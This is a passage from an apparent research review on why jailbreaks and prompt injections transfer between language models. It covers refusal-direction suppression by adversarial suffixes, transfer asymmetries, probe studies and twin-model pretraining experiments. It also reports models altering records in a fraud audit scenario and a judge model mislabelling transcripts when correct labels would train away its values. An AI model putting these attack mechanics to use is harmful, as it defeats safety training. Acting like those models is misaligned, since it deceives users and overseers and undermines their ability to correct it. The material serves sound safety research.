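The fraud scenario transferred more widely. Although much of it was refined against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Opus 4.5 did so in only two. Adapting the scenario to its source models can't explain such high rates in other models. A model's family only partly predicted its results. The five Claude models altered records in 0 to 8 runs and the two GPT models in 13 and 17, but the three Gemini models did so in 0, 6 and 13. Small differences between models are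 weak evidence with only 20 runs each, since even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

The choice of auditor can change these comparisons, and models that look very different under a weak auditor may score nearly the same under a strong one. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces an auditing agent that works on real command-line tools, whereas Petri's auditor simulates them. Petri's harm scores for different models ranged from 13 to 56, but ANCHOR's ranged only from 72.3 to 82.8. The largest gap was on Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. The researchers were testing their own tool, and its different environment may account for some of the gap.

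In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving a Petri auditor a codebase sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour the auditor elicited, and giving it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit.

Using one judge for every model does not guarantee equal treatment either. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when the prompt implied that a correct label would help train this behaviour away, and in 3% when the prompt implied the opposite. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11% of calls under the first condition. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that matter to Claude, so these rates can't be used to rank the judges in general, but a judge could favour models that share its values.

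The design used in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) could measure overlap directly. An auditor ran 20 audits on each of several fine-tuned models, and the researchers kept the 50 most concerning prompts from each model. They then sent the pooled prompts to every model and used the same judge for all the replies. Their aim was to compare training methods, but the design would also suit models A and B. Sorting the prompts by source model would give the carry-over rate in both directions, and adding some low-scoring prompts would provide the missing base rate.

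## What happens inside a model when an attack carries over

Success rates can show that a prompt breaks both model A and model B, but not whether it works the same way on each. To find out, researchers look at the internal activations of open-weight models. Much of this work uses a simple measure of how close a model is to refusing.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction among the activations. To find it, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

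refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Adding this direction to the activations on a harmless prompt tends to make the model refuse, and removing it on a harmful prompt tends to make the model comply. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied much the same subtraction and the same two checks to newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

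Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is then (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The projection of an activation measures how far it lies along this direction:

projection = (activation · direction) ÷ length of the direction

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a harmful request with the activation (6, 3), the projection is (6 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 5 = 6. Suppose a suffix, a string placed after the request, moves the activation to (2, 1).

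| | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful prompt | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Average harmless prompt | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmful request alone | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Same request with the suffix | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

The suffix lowers the activation's projection onto the refusal direction from 6 to 2, so its push is 6 − 2 = 4. The activation moves √20, or about 4.5 units, in total because it also shifts at right angles to that direction, by √(20 − 16) = 2 units according to Pythagoras. The harmful request's projection onto the refusal direction is now close to that of a harmless one.

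Arditi and colleagues saw this happen with a real suffix on a small Qwen model. Across 128 harmful instructions, the suffix reduced alignment with the refusal direction to nearly the level of harmless instructions. Random suffixes left it high, so the effect came from the particular tokens and not just from adding text.

### Which suffixes transfer between requests

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Ball and colleagues tested whether push explains which suffixes transfer. They studied the chat models Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). For each model, they tried each of its 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests that suffix had not been built for, which gave 990,000 combinations of source request, suffix and target request.

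These large numbers are for transfer between requests on one model. For transfer between models, the analysis covers only Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 suffix-request pairs in each direction.

The table shows the researchers' logistic regression estimates of how much the logarithm of the odds of success changes when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The first three rows come from separate regressions, and the next three from a joint regression that also includes interactions between the factors. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

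| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's own projection, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Request's own projection, joint | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Push, joint | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
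| Variance explained by the joint factors | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% |

When each factor was considered alone, push was the strongest predictor of success on every model. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. In the joint regression, push remained the strongest predictor except on Vicuna, where the request's own projection had a larger effect.

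On Qwen and Llama 2, a request's projection seems irrelevant by itself, but in the joint regression a higher projection predicts a lower chance of success. One explanation is that success depends on where the activation ends up. Suppose two requests start with projections of 6 and 8, and a suffix lowers both to 2. Both attacks succeed, so the starting point seems not to matter. But if a suffix lowers both by 4, they end at 2 and 4, and the second request is harder to break.

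The orthogonal shift helps on all four models when considered alone, but its effect shrinks or reverses once the regression includes push. Suffixes that move the activation a long way probably tend to produce both a large shift and a large push, so the effect estimated for the shift alone includes some of the effect of push.

Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variance (on Qwen) and almost none on Vicuna. Differences among individual requests and among individual suffixes mattered far more. For the tester with 100 prompts, this suggests that a suffix's success on one fraud request, for example, is weak evidence that it will work better on other fraud requests than on requests about other topics.

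The strong results for push are partly unsurprising, because the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the instruction, just before the model replied. By then the model may already have been close to refusing or complying, so push could be an early sign of the outcome as much as a cause of it.

Ball and colleagues therefore also changed the factors deliberately. When they reworded requests, versions with a higher projection were harder to break, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. When they made the search on Llama 3.2 favour a larger push, success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. At the strongest settings, both changes made the search less successful than the original. The experiments support a causal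 role for push, but the researchers measured success on the model they had searched, not on another one.

### Why failures spread from harder models to easier ones

Llama 3.2 is harder to break than Qwen, and suffixes found on Llama 3.2 transferred better than those found on Qwen. In Ball and colleagues' regression, the pattern for transfer to Qwen was much the same as within Qwen, and success was more likely when the push was stronger. No factor had a significant effect on transfer to Llama 3.2, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

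Other researchers have found the same asymmetry with different kinds of prompt. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *CCJA* that jailbreaks found by search lost at most 5% of their success when moved from Llama 2 or Llama 3 to weaker models, but typically lost about 20% in the other direction.

A simple threshold would produce this asymmetry. Suppose models A and B both give a request a projection of 6. A, which is easy to break, refuses only if the projection is above 4, while B refuses if it is above 1, so a suffix needs a push of at least 2 to break A and at least 5 to break B. Suppose a tester has six suffixes, with pushes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on both models.

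| | A, the easier model | B, the harder model |
|---|---|---|
| Push needed | 2 | 5 |
| Suffixes that work | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Of these, also work on the other model | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Every attack that breaks model B also breaks model A, but most attacks that break A are too weak to break B. The models have the same weakness and differ only in how strong an attack must be to exploit it.

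However, asymmetry is not evidence that the models share a weakness. Even if a suffix's push on one model were unrelated to its push on the other, B's successful suffixes would break A five times in six, and A's would break B only two times in six. The Llama 3.2 and Qwen result has this problem. Ball and colleagues also did not limit the comparison to suffixes that had worked on their source model.

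A better test keeps the target the same and changes the source, so that the target's general weakness affects every rate equally. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides such data. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a file, which makes the agent act against its user's wishes. In a public competition, 464 people wrote injections against 13 models. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful injections on all 13 models and two others.

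Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest target. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 transferred to Opus at rates of 1% to 5%, and those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a rate above 10%. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus transferred to every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had broken stronger models did better on the same target, so the target's weakness can't explain the difference. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that can overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions.

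The threshold account fits these results without assuming a special class of fundamental flaw, since a strong enough attack would have the same effect. But there are other explanations. People broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the 44 successful attacks on it come from a smaller set, which may be easier on every model. Sonnet's higher rate on Opus could reflect similar training at the same company. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the competition. The asymmetry resembles the one for jailbreaks, but an agent that follows a hidden instruction may not be failing because of its refusal direction.

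### Different attacks may work in different ways

If all jailbreaks worked by pushing activations along the same direction, a classifier trained to recognize successful prompts from some attack methods should also recognize successful prompts from others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. On five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of a prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed.

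Probes trained on examples of every method were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the missing method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. The highest averages all came from Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training. On the other four models, the averages were between 41% and 64%.

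Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt, and that these features are not simply directions in the activations. Experiments that changed the activations support the second conclusion. The models complied with 21% of plain harmful requests on average when their activations were left unchanged, 28% when a linear probe guided the changes, and 41% when a non-linear probe did.

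The first conclusion is less secure because a probe's accuracy depends on the cutoff it uses to separate success from failure. Suppose a new method succeeds on 40% of requests, and the probe ranks the requests correctly but scores all of them above its cutoff. The probe will predict success every time and be right only 40% of the time, even though it has learned something that carries over. Reporting the AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff, would distinguish this error from a real failure to generalize. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

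The probe results do not necessarily contradict those of Ball and colleagues, who studied only token-string attacks. A role-play and a token string could both suppress refusal through quite different features of the prompt. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this idea some support. The paper breaks a model's activations into many separate features and reports that the features linked to refusal overlapped by more than 60% across different harmful instructions. However, these features behaved differently in the two models studied. A prompt that suppresses the refusal signal in one model may therefore not suppress it in another, even if both models depend on such a signal.

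On this account, the tester should not expect a single transfer rate for all 100 prompts. Model B might be vulnerable to the role-plays that worked on Model A but not to the token strings. The probe study can't show whether this happens, because it used only one model and tested whether predictors carry over between attack methods.

### Attacks on shared inputs and on private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* distinguishes attacks on shared inputs from attacks on a model's own representations. This distinction gives a different explanation of transfer, based on where the attack enters the model.

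The paper's proof generalizes the earlier example of two networks with identical outputs and differently ordered units. The first network turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation r, and multiplies these by a list of weights w to get its output, w · r. The second has the same representation after a linear change, such as a rotation, and its weights compensate exactly. If an attacker adds a small change to the representation, its effect depends on how the second network's representation is rotated. For the attack that does the most damage to the first network,

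effect on the second network ÷ effect on the first = cos θ

where θ is the angle by which the rotation turns the weights. With a random rotation, the effect on the second network is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one, and it shrinks as the representation gets larger. With 4,096 numbers, the average size is about 1.2% of the original effect.

This setting favours the conclusion about inputs, because two networks with identical outputs must fail on the same inputs. Real models' outputs differ, so transfer studies have to measure how often the models fail on the same prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

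To test the idea on less artificial models, the researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that weren't used to find them. Attacks on the internal layers transferred much less, although those on the first layer sometimes had a modest effect.

In the language model experiments, the attacks were soft prompts, lists of numbers that a search adjusts freely and that take the place of ordinary tokens in the input. Soft prompts found on one model had almost no effect on independently developed models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model (the original and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs). The activations of these versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The soft prompts varied greatly in strength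 from one search to the next, even on the model they were found on, which weakens the evidence that they don't transfer between independent models.

The researchers also searched for text strings on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, without any image. The results confirm that text attacks can transfer, but sharing an input is not enough, since a single string could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target used language models from the same family.

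Images are harder for the theory to explain, because an image is also an input, yet Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks hardly transferred. They argue that the network connecting the vision component to the language model turns the same picture into very different numbers in each model, so changing the picture acts like changing the language model's internal representation. To test this, they ran the search on the connecting network's output, and the resulting attacks did transfer. This supports the idea that the connecting network blocks transfer, although it makes the line between inputs and representations less clear than the theory suggests.

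### How the explanations fit together

For an attack to carry over, model B must respond to the prompt in roughly the way A does, and the effect must be strong enough to overcome B's resistance. The theory of shared inputs explains the first requirement, and the threshold account the second. The threshold account alone can't explain the image results, because it would predict that strong attacks from any source break weak targets. Shared inputs don't explain why attacks from models that are harder to break tend to transfer better.

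Together, these studies also suggest why some readable prompts transfer better than token strings. Models trained on similar text should respond similarly to a story or a role, because they have seen many examples of both. They are less likely to respond similarly to a string that resembles nothing in their training text, so the string can push model A strongly and model B hardly at all. This explanation is plausible, but the studies do not test it directly.

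The explanations conflict over whether models need similar representations for attacks to transfer. In the proof, text attacks transfer perfectly no matter how much the representations differ. Angell and colleagues, however, found better transfer between models with more similar representations. Both results can hold if similarity is only a proxy for what drives transfer, which Angell and colleagues acknowledged is possible. If the representations themselves cause the shared failures, as they believe, the proof omits something important.

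The disagreement between the regression and probe studies is harder to settle, because the studies used different attacks and measures of success. Ball and colleagues show that push correlates with success for token strings, but they do not report whether a suffix's push on one model predicts its push on another. A study could measure this separately for token strings, role-plays and ciphers, using the same requests on both models. If push on one model predicted push on the other for every kind of attack, that would favour a shared mechanism. If it did so for only some kinds, the tester would have to estimate transfer separately for each kind of prompt in the set.

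## What shared pretraining and shared safety data predict

Two models can fail on the same prompts because they were pretrained on similar web text, because they started from the same base model, or because they learned refusal from the same safety examples. Researchers can rarely separate these causes by studying released models, since models in one family usually share all of them and developers seldom publish their data. Chang and colleagues trained their own models instead, so they knew exactly what each pair had in common. They asked whether pretraining a model again on the same data and giving it the same safety training would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

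### How the experiment separated data from training runs

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models built to compare pretraining data, which covers 25 data recipes. Some recipes are separate corpora, such as C4 and Dolma, but many are filtered versions or mixtures of the same few. For each recipe, the experiment used three base models with one billion parameters each, pretrained on 100 billion tokens each. The three differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.

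Chang and colleagues post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, using the same examples in a different order. They used Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe that puts the safety data in the fine-tuning stage. This gave them 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

Two models built on the same base model differ only in the order of their post-training examples. The researchers call them MZ twins, after monozygotic (identical) twins. Other pairs come from separate pretraining runs that used the same recipe, and the rest share neither a run nor a recipe. All 150 models had the same safety data, so even the least related pairs were more alike than most models from rival companies.

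Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, for about 9.6 million responses across all models. The public WildJailbreak set supplied 2,000 of the prompts, and the other 1,212 were human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. A model's vulnerability profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on these prompts. The correlation between two profiles is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together exactly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if the rates are unrelated.

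The prompts came from existing collections, not from a search on any of the 150 models. The experiment therefore shows how far models share vulnerabilities to known, mostly readable jailbreaks rather than to strings fitted to one model's parameters.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, the number of compliant responses in 20 will fall between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. Even a model compared with itself would therefore show a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

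corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A model's reliability is the correlation one would expect between its profile and a second profile from 20 fresh responses. To estimate it, the researchers split each prompt's responses into two halves of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. Ten responses are noisier than 20, so they adjusted the result upwards:

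reliability = 2 × correlation between halves ÷ (1 + correlation between halves)

If the halves correlate at 0.82, the reliability is 1.64 ÷ 1.82, or 0.90. If models A and B both have this reliability and their observed correlation is 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.75 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.83. Sampling noise explains the difference between 0.75 and 0.83, and the gap between 0.83 and 1 reflects differences between the models. The correction does not remove judge errors that recur every time a model answers the same prompt.

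In an early set of 12 models, reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953, and the correction raised the average correlation between twins from 0.930 to 0.984. To check the correction, the researchers post-trained the same 12 models again with the same seeds but changed how the processors divided the work. The observed correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, which the correction raised to 0.9999. The correction therefore gives almost exactly 1 when two models are nearly identical, so the twins' 0.984 reflects a small but real difference.

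### Two runs on the same data

The table compares the three kinds of pair on four measures.

| | Twins (same run) | Same recipe, different runs | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Carry-over of prompts that reliably break the first model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Second model's rate ÷ first model's, on the first model's weakest tenth of prompts | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
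| Template leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse on the second model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The run mattered more than the data in all 25 recipes, although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the data would matter at least as much. The least similar twins, which share a run, correlated at 0.966, higher than the 0.857 for the most similar models from separate runs on one recipe.

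For twins, a straight-line prediction from one model's rates can account for about 97% of the variation in the other's. The share is about 66% for separate runs of the same recipe and 61% for models with different recipes. These shares are the squares of the correlations.

The experiment weakens one explanation for shared failures. Zou and colleagues suspected that any language models trained on similar sources would show some transfer. In the experiment they did, but training on exactly the same data added little compared with training on similar data.

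The comparison probably understates the effect of data, because many of the recipes overlap heavily. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models correlated at 0.794 across separate runs but at 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, changing the data lowered the correlation nearly as much as changing the run did. Models from two companies with very different corpora might differ in the same way.

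The carry-over rates follow much the same pattern as the correlations. From left to right in the table, they are 3.5, 2.8 and 2.7 times what chance would give. Many of the prompts that miss the 90% threshold on the second model still work most of the time. The third row covers the 322 prompts that the first model most often failed to refuse. A model from a separate run on the same data failed to refuse them only about 7% less often, a ratio of about 0.93. A random tenth of prompts would have given a ratio of at least 0.53, because the judge labelled an average of 52.8% of responses to all prompts as non-refusals. An attacker who can try a prompt several times would notice little difference between the two runs.

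The ranking of attacks is much less stable. HarmBench's human jailbreaks reuse 91 templates, so Chang and colleagues could find the template with the highest success rate on each model. The best template was the same for both models in 67% of twin pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Random picks would match about 1% of the time, so 27% still reflects some agreement. Each template's success rate is noisy because it comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, but this noise affects twins too.

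Larger leads reversed less often, but some still did. When one template beat another by more than 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a separate run in 8.9% of cases and on a twin in 0.05%. A 15-point lead for role-play template X over template Y on model A therefore does not show that X is stronger in general. The ranking may change even if A's developer repeats the same pretraining.

### Would larger models agree more?

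All 150 models have a billion parameters and the same basic architecture. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with smaller models on one recipe. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. They had predicted that the gap would shrink steadily with size, which would have fitted the Platonic hypothesis that models converge as they improve.

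The results do not establish such a trend. The two smaller sizes did not differ reliably, and the direction of the trend depended on how the judge labelled responses. When it labelled them as harmful or harmless instead of as refusals or non-refusals, the gap rose from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest. On average, 78% of the smallest models' responses were also non-refusals, which left less variation between prompts to compare.

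Testing larger models would take a lot of compute because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. In an earlier study that Chang and colleagues cite, ten runs with 7 billion parameters each took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Separate runs of a commercial-scale model could still agree more closely than these small ones do.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so one might expect a second run from the same seed to reproduce the model and its failures. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the base models twice more from its original seed.

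The weights nevertheless diverged at the first training step in a short test of such runs, probably because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. By the end of pretraining, the distance between a rerun's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

The researchers post-trained each of these three base models with four different seeds and compared the models' failures. Failures correlated at 0.844 between different runs with the same seed, 0.814 between runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between twins. Sharing a seed therefore closed about 18% of the gap between different-seed runs and twins. In a related test, runs that shared only their starting weights or only their data order agreed no more closely than runs that shared neither.

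Twin models evidently have similar failures because they come from the same finished base model, and repeating the original training recipe is not enough to reproduce those failures. Small chance differences in pretraining seem to influence which jailbreaks work after safety training. However, the reruns cover only one base model, and the reported uncertainty reflects the choice of prompts, not variation among base models.

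A run's failures are also distinctive enough to identify it. The researchers took one of the two models from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched each remaining model to the reference with the most similar profile. They found the correct run all 75 times. With only 50 random prompts, they still found it 98% of the time on average. Identifying the data recipe was much harder, even with more reference models. For models from runs not represented among the references, the match was correct in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by guessing.

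### What differs inside two runs

Ball and colleagues did not report whether a suffix's push along the refusal direction is similar across models. Chang and colleagues ran a closely related test of where each complete jailbreak prompt falls along that direction in different runs.

The prompts had similar positions along the refusal direction in twins, but their positions differed much more between separate runs. The gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.401 for these positions, compared with 0.173 for refusal behaviour. The differences in position could still have been a by-product of the differences in behaviour, so the researchers changed the positions directly. For each prompt, they replaced the position in a model from one run with that in a model from another run, after putting both on the same scale, and then sampled new responses from the edited model.

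They measured how far this closed the distance between separate runs and twins:

closure = (correlation after the edit − correlation before) ÷ (correlation between twins − correlation before)

Suppose two models from separate runs correlate at 0.82 before the edit and 0.90 after it, while twins correlate at 0.98. The edit closes 0.08 of the 0.16 gap, a closure of 50%. The measured average across 12 pairings was 49%, so a single number per prompt, applied at one layer, accounted for about half the difference in correlation between models that share a run and models that don't.

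The control tests make a trivial explanation unlikely. When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike than before the edit. Applying the edit at a different layer and position had almost no effect on average. The test covers only one data recipe, but it supports the idea that a prompt can fail to transfer because it falls at a different point on the second model's refusal scale.

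### How often a model breaks

Two models can be most vulnerable to the same prompts but fail at different overall rates. If model A complies with three prompts 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and model B complies with them 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, their compliance rates correlate perfectly even though A complies 1.5 times as often. The correlations above therefore don't show which model is safer overall.

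A developer's choice of data recipe can make a model easier to break in general while having little effect on which jailbreaks work best. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in average vulnerability among the 150 models into three parts, after adjusting for the judge's tendency to mistake refusals for compliance. The recipe accounted for 49%, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%.

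The recipe's 49% share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. It also depends on the judge. With a different refusal classifier and no adjustment for its errors, the recipe's share was 23% and the run's was 49%. The evidence that the recipe matters more than the run is weaker than the evidence that the recipe affects the rate more than the pattern.

Comparing single models is unreliable in either case. The researchers repeatedly picked one model from each of two recipes and compared how often they broke. In 23.4% of comparisons, the result was the reverse of the one from averaging all six models per recipe. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by about 3.4 percentage points, as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to about 2 points. If one company's model breaks 3 points less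 often than another's, the companies' methods may not be the reason.

### Replacing the safety data

All the models so far learned to refuse from the same 110,800 safety examples. To test whether the results depended on these examples, Chang and colleagues replaced them with an equal number from other public sources, then post-trained three base models again with a single recipe. They did not change the preference data or the other 87% of the fine-tuning examples.

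The run mattered about as much with the new safety data as with the original. In the new set of models, twins agreed more closely than separate runs by 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds with the original data. These results do not show whether two models with different safety data fail on the same prompts.

An appendix to the paper tests that directly by comparing models across the two sets of safety data. The table gives the corrected correlations for all prompts together and for each source separately.

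| | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Overall, changing the safety data had a much larger effect than changing the pretraining run. Two models with the same base model but different safety data agreed far less than two models from separate pretraining runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and because of this result they limit their main claim to models with the same post-training.

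Nearly all of this effect came from the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included 49,965 training examples from WildJailbreak, and the replacement data included none. Models trained on those examples probably learned to refuse the same kinds of WildJailbreak prompt, so they failed on the same remaining ones. But on the human-written jailbreaks, sharing a pretraining run mattered more than sharing safety data (0.821 versus 0.773).

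The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and it rests on three base models and one alternative set of safety data. It still suggests that shared safety data matters most for attacks that resemble its examples. Two developers who train against the same public collection of jailbreaks may end up with the same weaknesses to similar attacks, as the usual explanation of jailbreaks predicts. The split also lends some support to Zou and colleagues' guess that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies helped their strings work on GPT-3.5.

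The influence of the pretraining run was still detectable after the safety data changed. When the researchers compared the 12 models with new safety data against references from all 75 runs, each model matched its own run best, but only by a small margin. The uncorrected correlation averaged 0.530 for the correct run and 0.501 for the best wrong one. With 50 random prompts, they identified the correct run only 14% of the time, compared with 98% when the safety data was the same.

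The models also broke far less often with the new safety data. Their average vulnerability, based on the judge's labels, fell from 0.49 to 0.25, a larger change than the difference between any two of the 25 pretraining recipes. The researchers had expected vulnerability to rise. Both sets of safety data contained exactly 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts, so the number of refusals can't explain the fall. A tester could therefore predict model B's behavior better from its safety data than from its pretraining corpus, at least among corpora as similar as these.

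### Why models with different data still agree

A correlation of 0.779 between models with different pretraining data is still high, partly because some prompts are weak or strong against almost any model. Most models refuse a blunt request for something dangerous, and many comply when a prompt uses one of the most effective templates. Two models with nothing else in common would respond similarly to those prompts.

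Chang and colleagues estimated this effect on the human-written jailbreaks, where the same templates and requests recur in many combinations. For each model, they calculated how strong each template was and how readily the model answered each request, then subtracted both from the results. Suppose a model complies 55% of the time on average. If one template raises this by 15 points and one request raises it by another 15, their combination should succeed 85% of the time. If it actually succeeds 90% of the time, the unexplained part is 5 points. Chang and colleagues then correlated these unexplained parts between models.

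The correlation on these prompts fell from 0.741 to 0.365 for models from different recipes and from 0.772 to 0.421 for separate runs on one recipe, but it was still 0.946 for twins. Most of the agreement between unrelated runs therefore came from templates and requests that were generally strong or weak. Only models from the same run largely agreed on which templates worked with which requests.

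The shared part still matters, because an attacker wants a template that works on most models. But if the prompts that broke A are strong jailbreaks, they will also tend to break B, and so would strong jailbreaks found on any other model. The tester can therefore infer little from their success on A about any special relationship between A and B.

However, only about 0.4% of the list, or roughly 13 prompts, reliably broke all 150 models, and about as many reliably failed against all of them. The models' shared weaknesses mostly make some prompts more successful than others across the group.

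Shared post-training accounts for another part of the 0.779, but the amount depends on the prompts. Between separate runs, changing the safety data lowered the correlation from 0.773 to 0.684 on the human jailbreaks and from 0.854 to 0.339 on WildJailbreak. The remaining 0.684 can't be attributed to the prompts alone, because the two groups still shared most of their other post-training, and about 4% of the unchanged preference examples matched prompts from the safety data that the researchers had removed.

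Ai2, the nonprofit institute behind the OLMo models, gave its released OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters nearly the same post-training as the 150 models, but much longer pretraining. The 150 models' average correlation with it was 0.636, well below the 0.779 for different recipes, even though the safety data was the same. The 0.779 figure should therefore not be taken as typical of models from different developers. Commercial developers also use their own safety data and more varied post-training, which could lower the agreement further.

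### Fine-tuned models inherit failures from their source

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a released model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) tested whether such models inherit the failures of their source model. The study ran a gradient-guided token search on seven released models and tried the resulting strings on five fine-tuned variants of each, trained for different tasks. In every family, strings found on the variants' own source model transferred best.

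Tan and colleagues scored each source by the share of all its strings that broke both the source and the variant. A low score can therefore mean that the search rarely worked on the source, or that the strings that broke the source did not break the variant. But each source scored best on its own variants, so the results did not depend only on how well the search worked. If they had, one source would have scored best on all the variants.

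This evidence is useful because it covers token strings, which usually transfer poorly and which Chang and colleagues' prompts did not include. It does not show that the failures came from pretraining, because the source models, including a chat version of Llama 2, had already received safety training, which their variants inherited. Chang and colleagues found that two models from one base model can differ greatly when their safety data differs, so the inherited safety training is an important part of the explanation.

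Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat supports the same conclusion. The two models shared a base model, but strings found on the imitation did not work on the original, although the original was also much harder to attack. A tester has good reason to expect model A's failures to carry over to model B if B is A with extra training on customer-service conversations, but much less reason if B's developer took only A's base model and did all the safety training itself.

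### When two models split late in pretraining

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) studied models that share part of their pretraining, unlike twins, which share all of it, and separate runs, which share none. The study split a partly trained OLMo 2 model, at 49 billion tokens, into six branches. Each branch was trained on a further 500 million tokens from one source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. All the branches then received the same fine-tuning and preference optimization.

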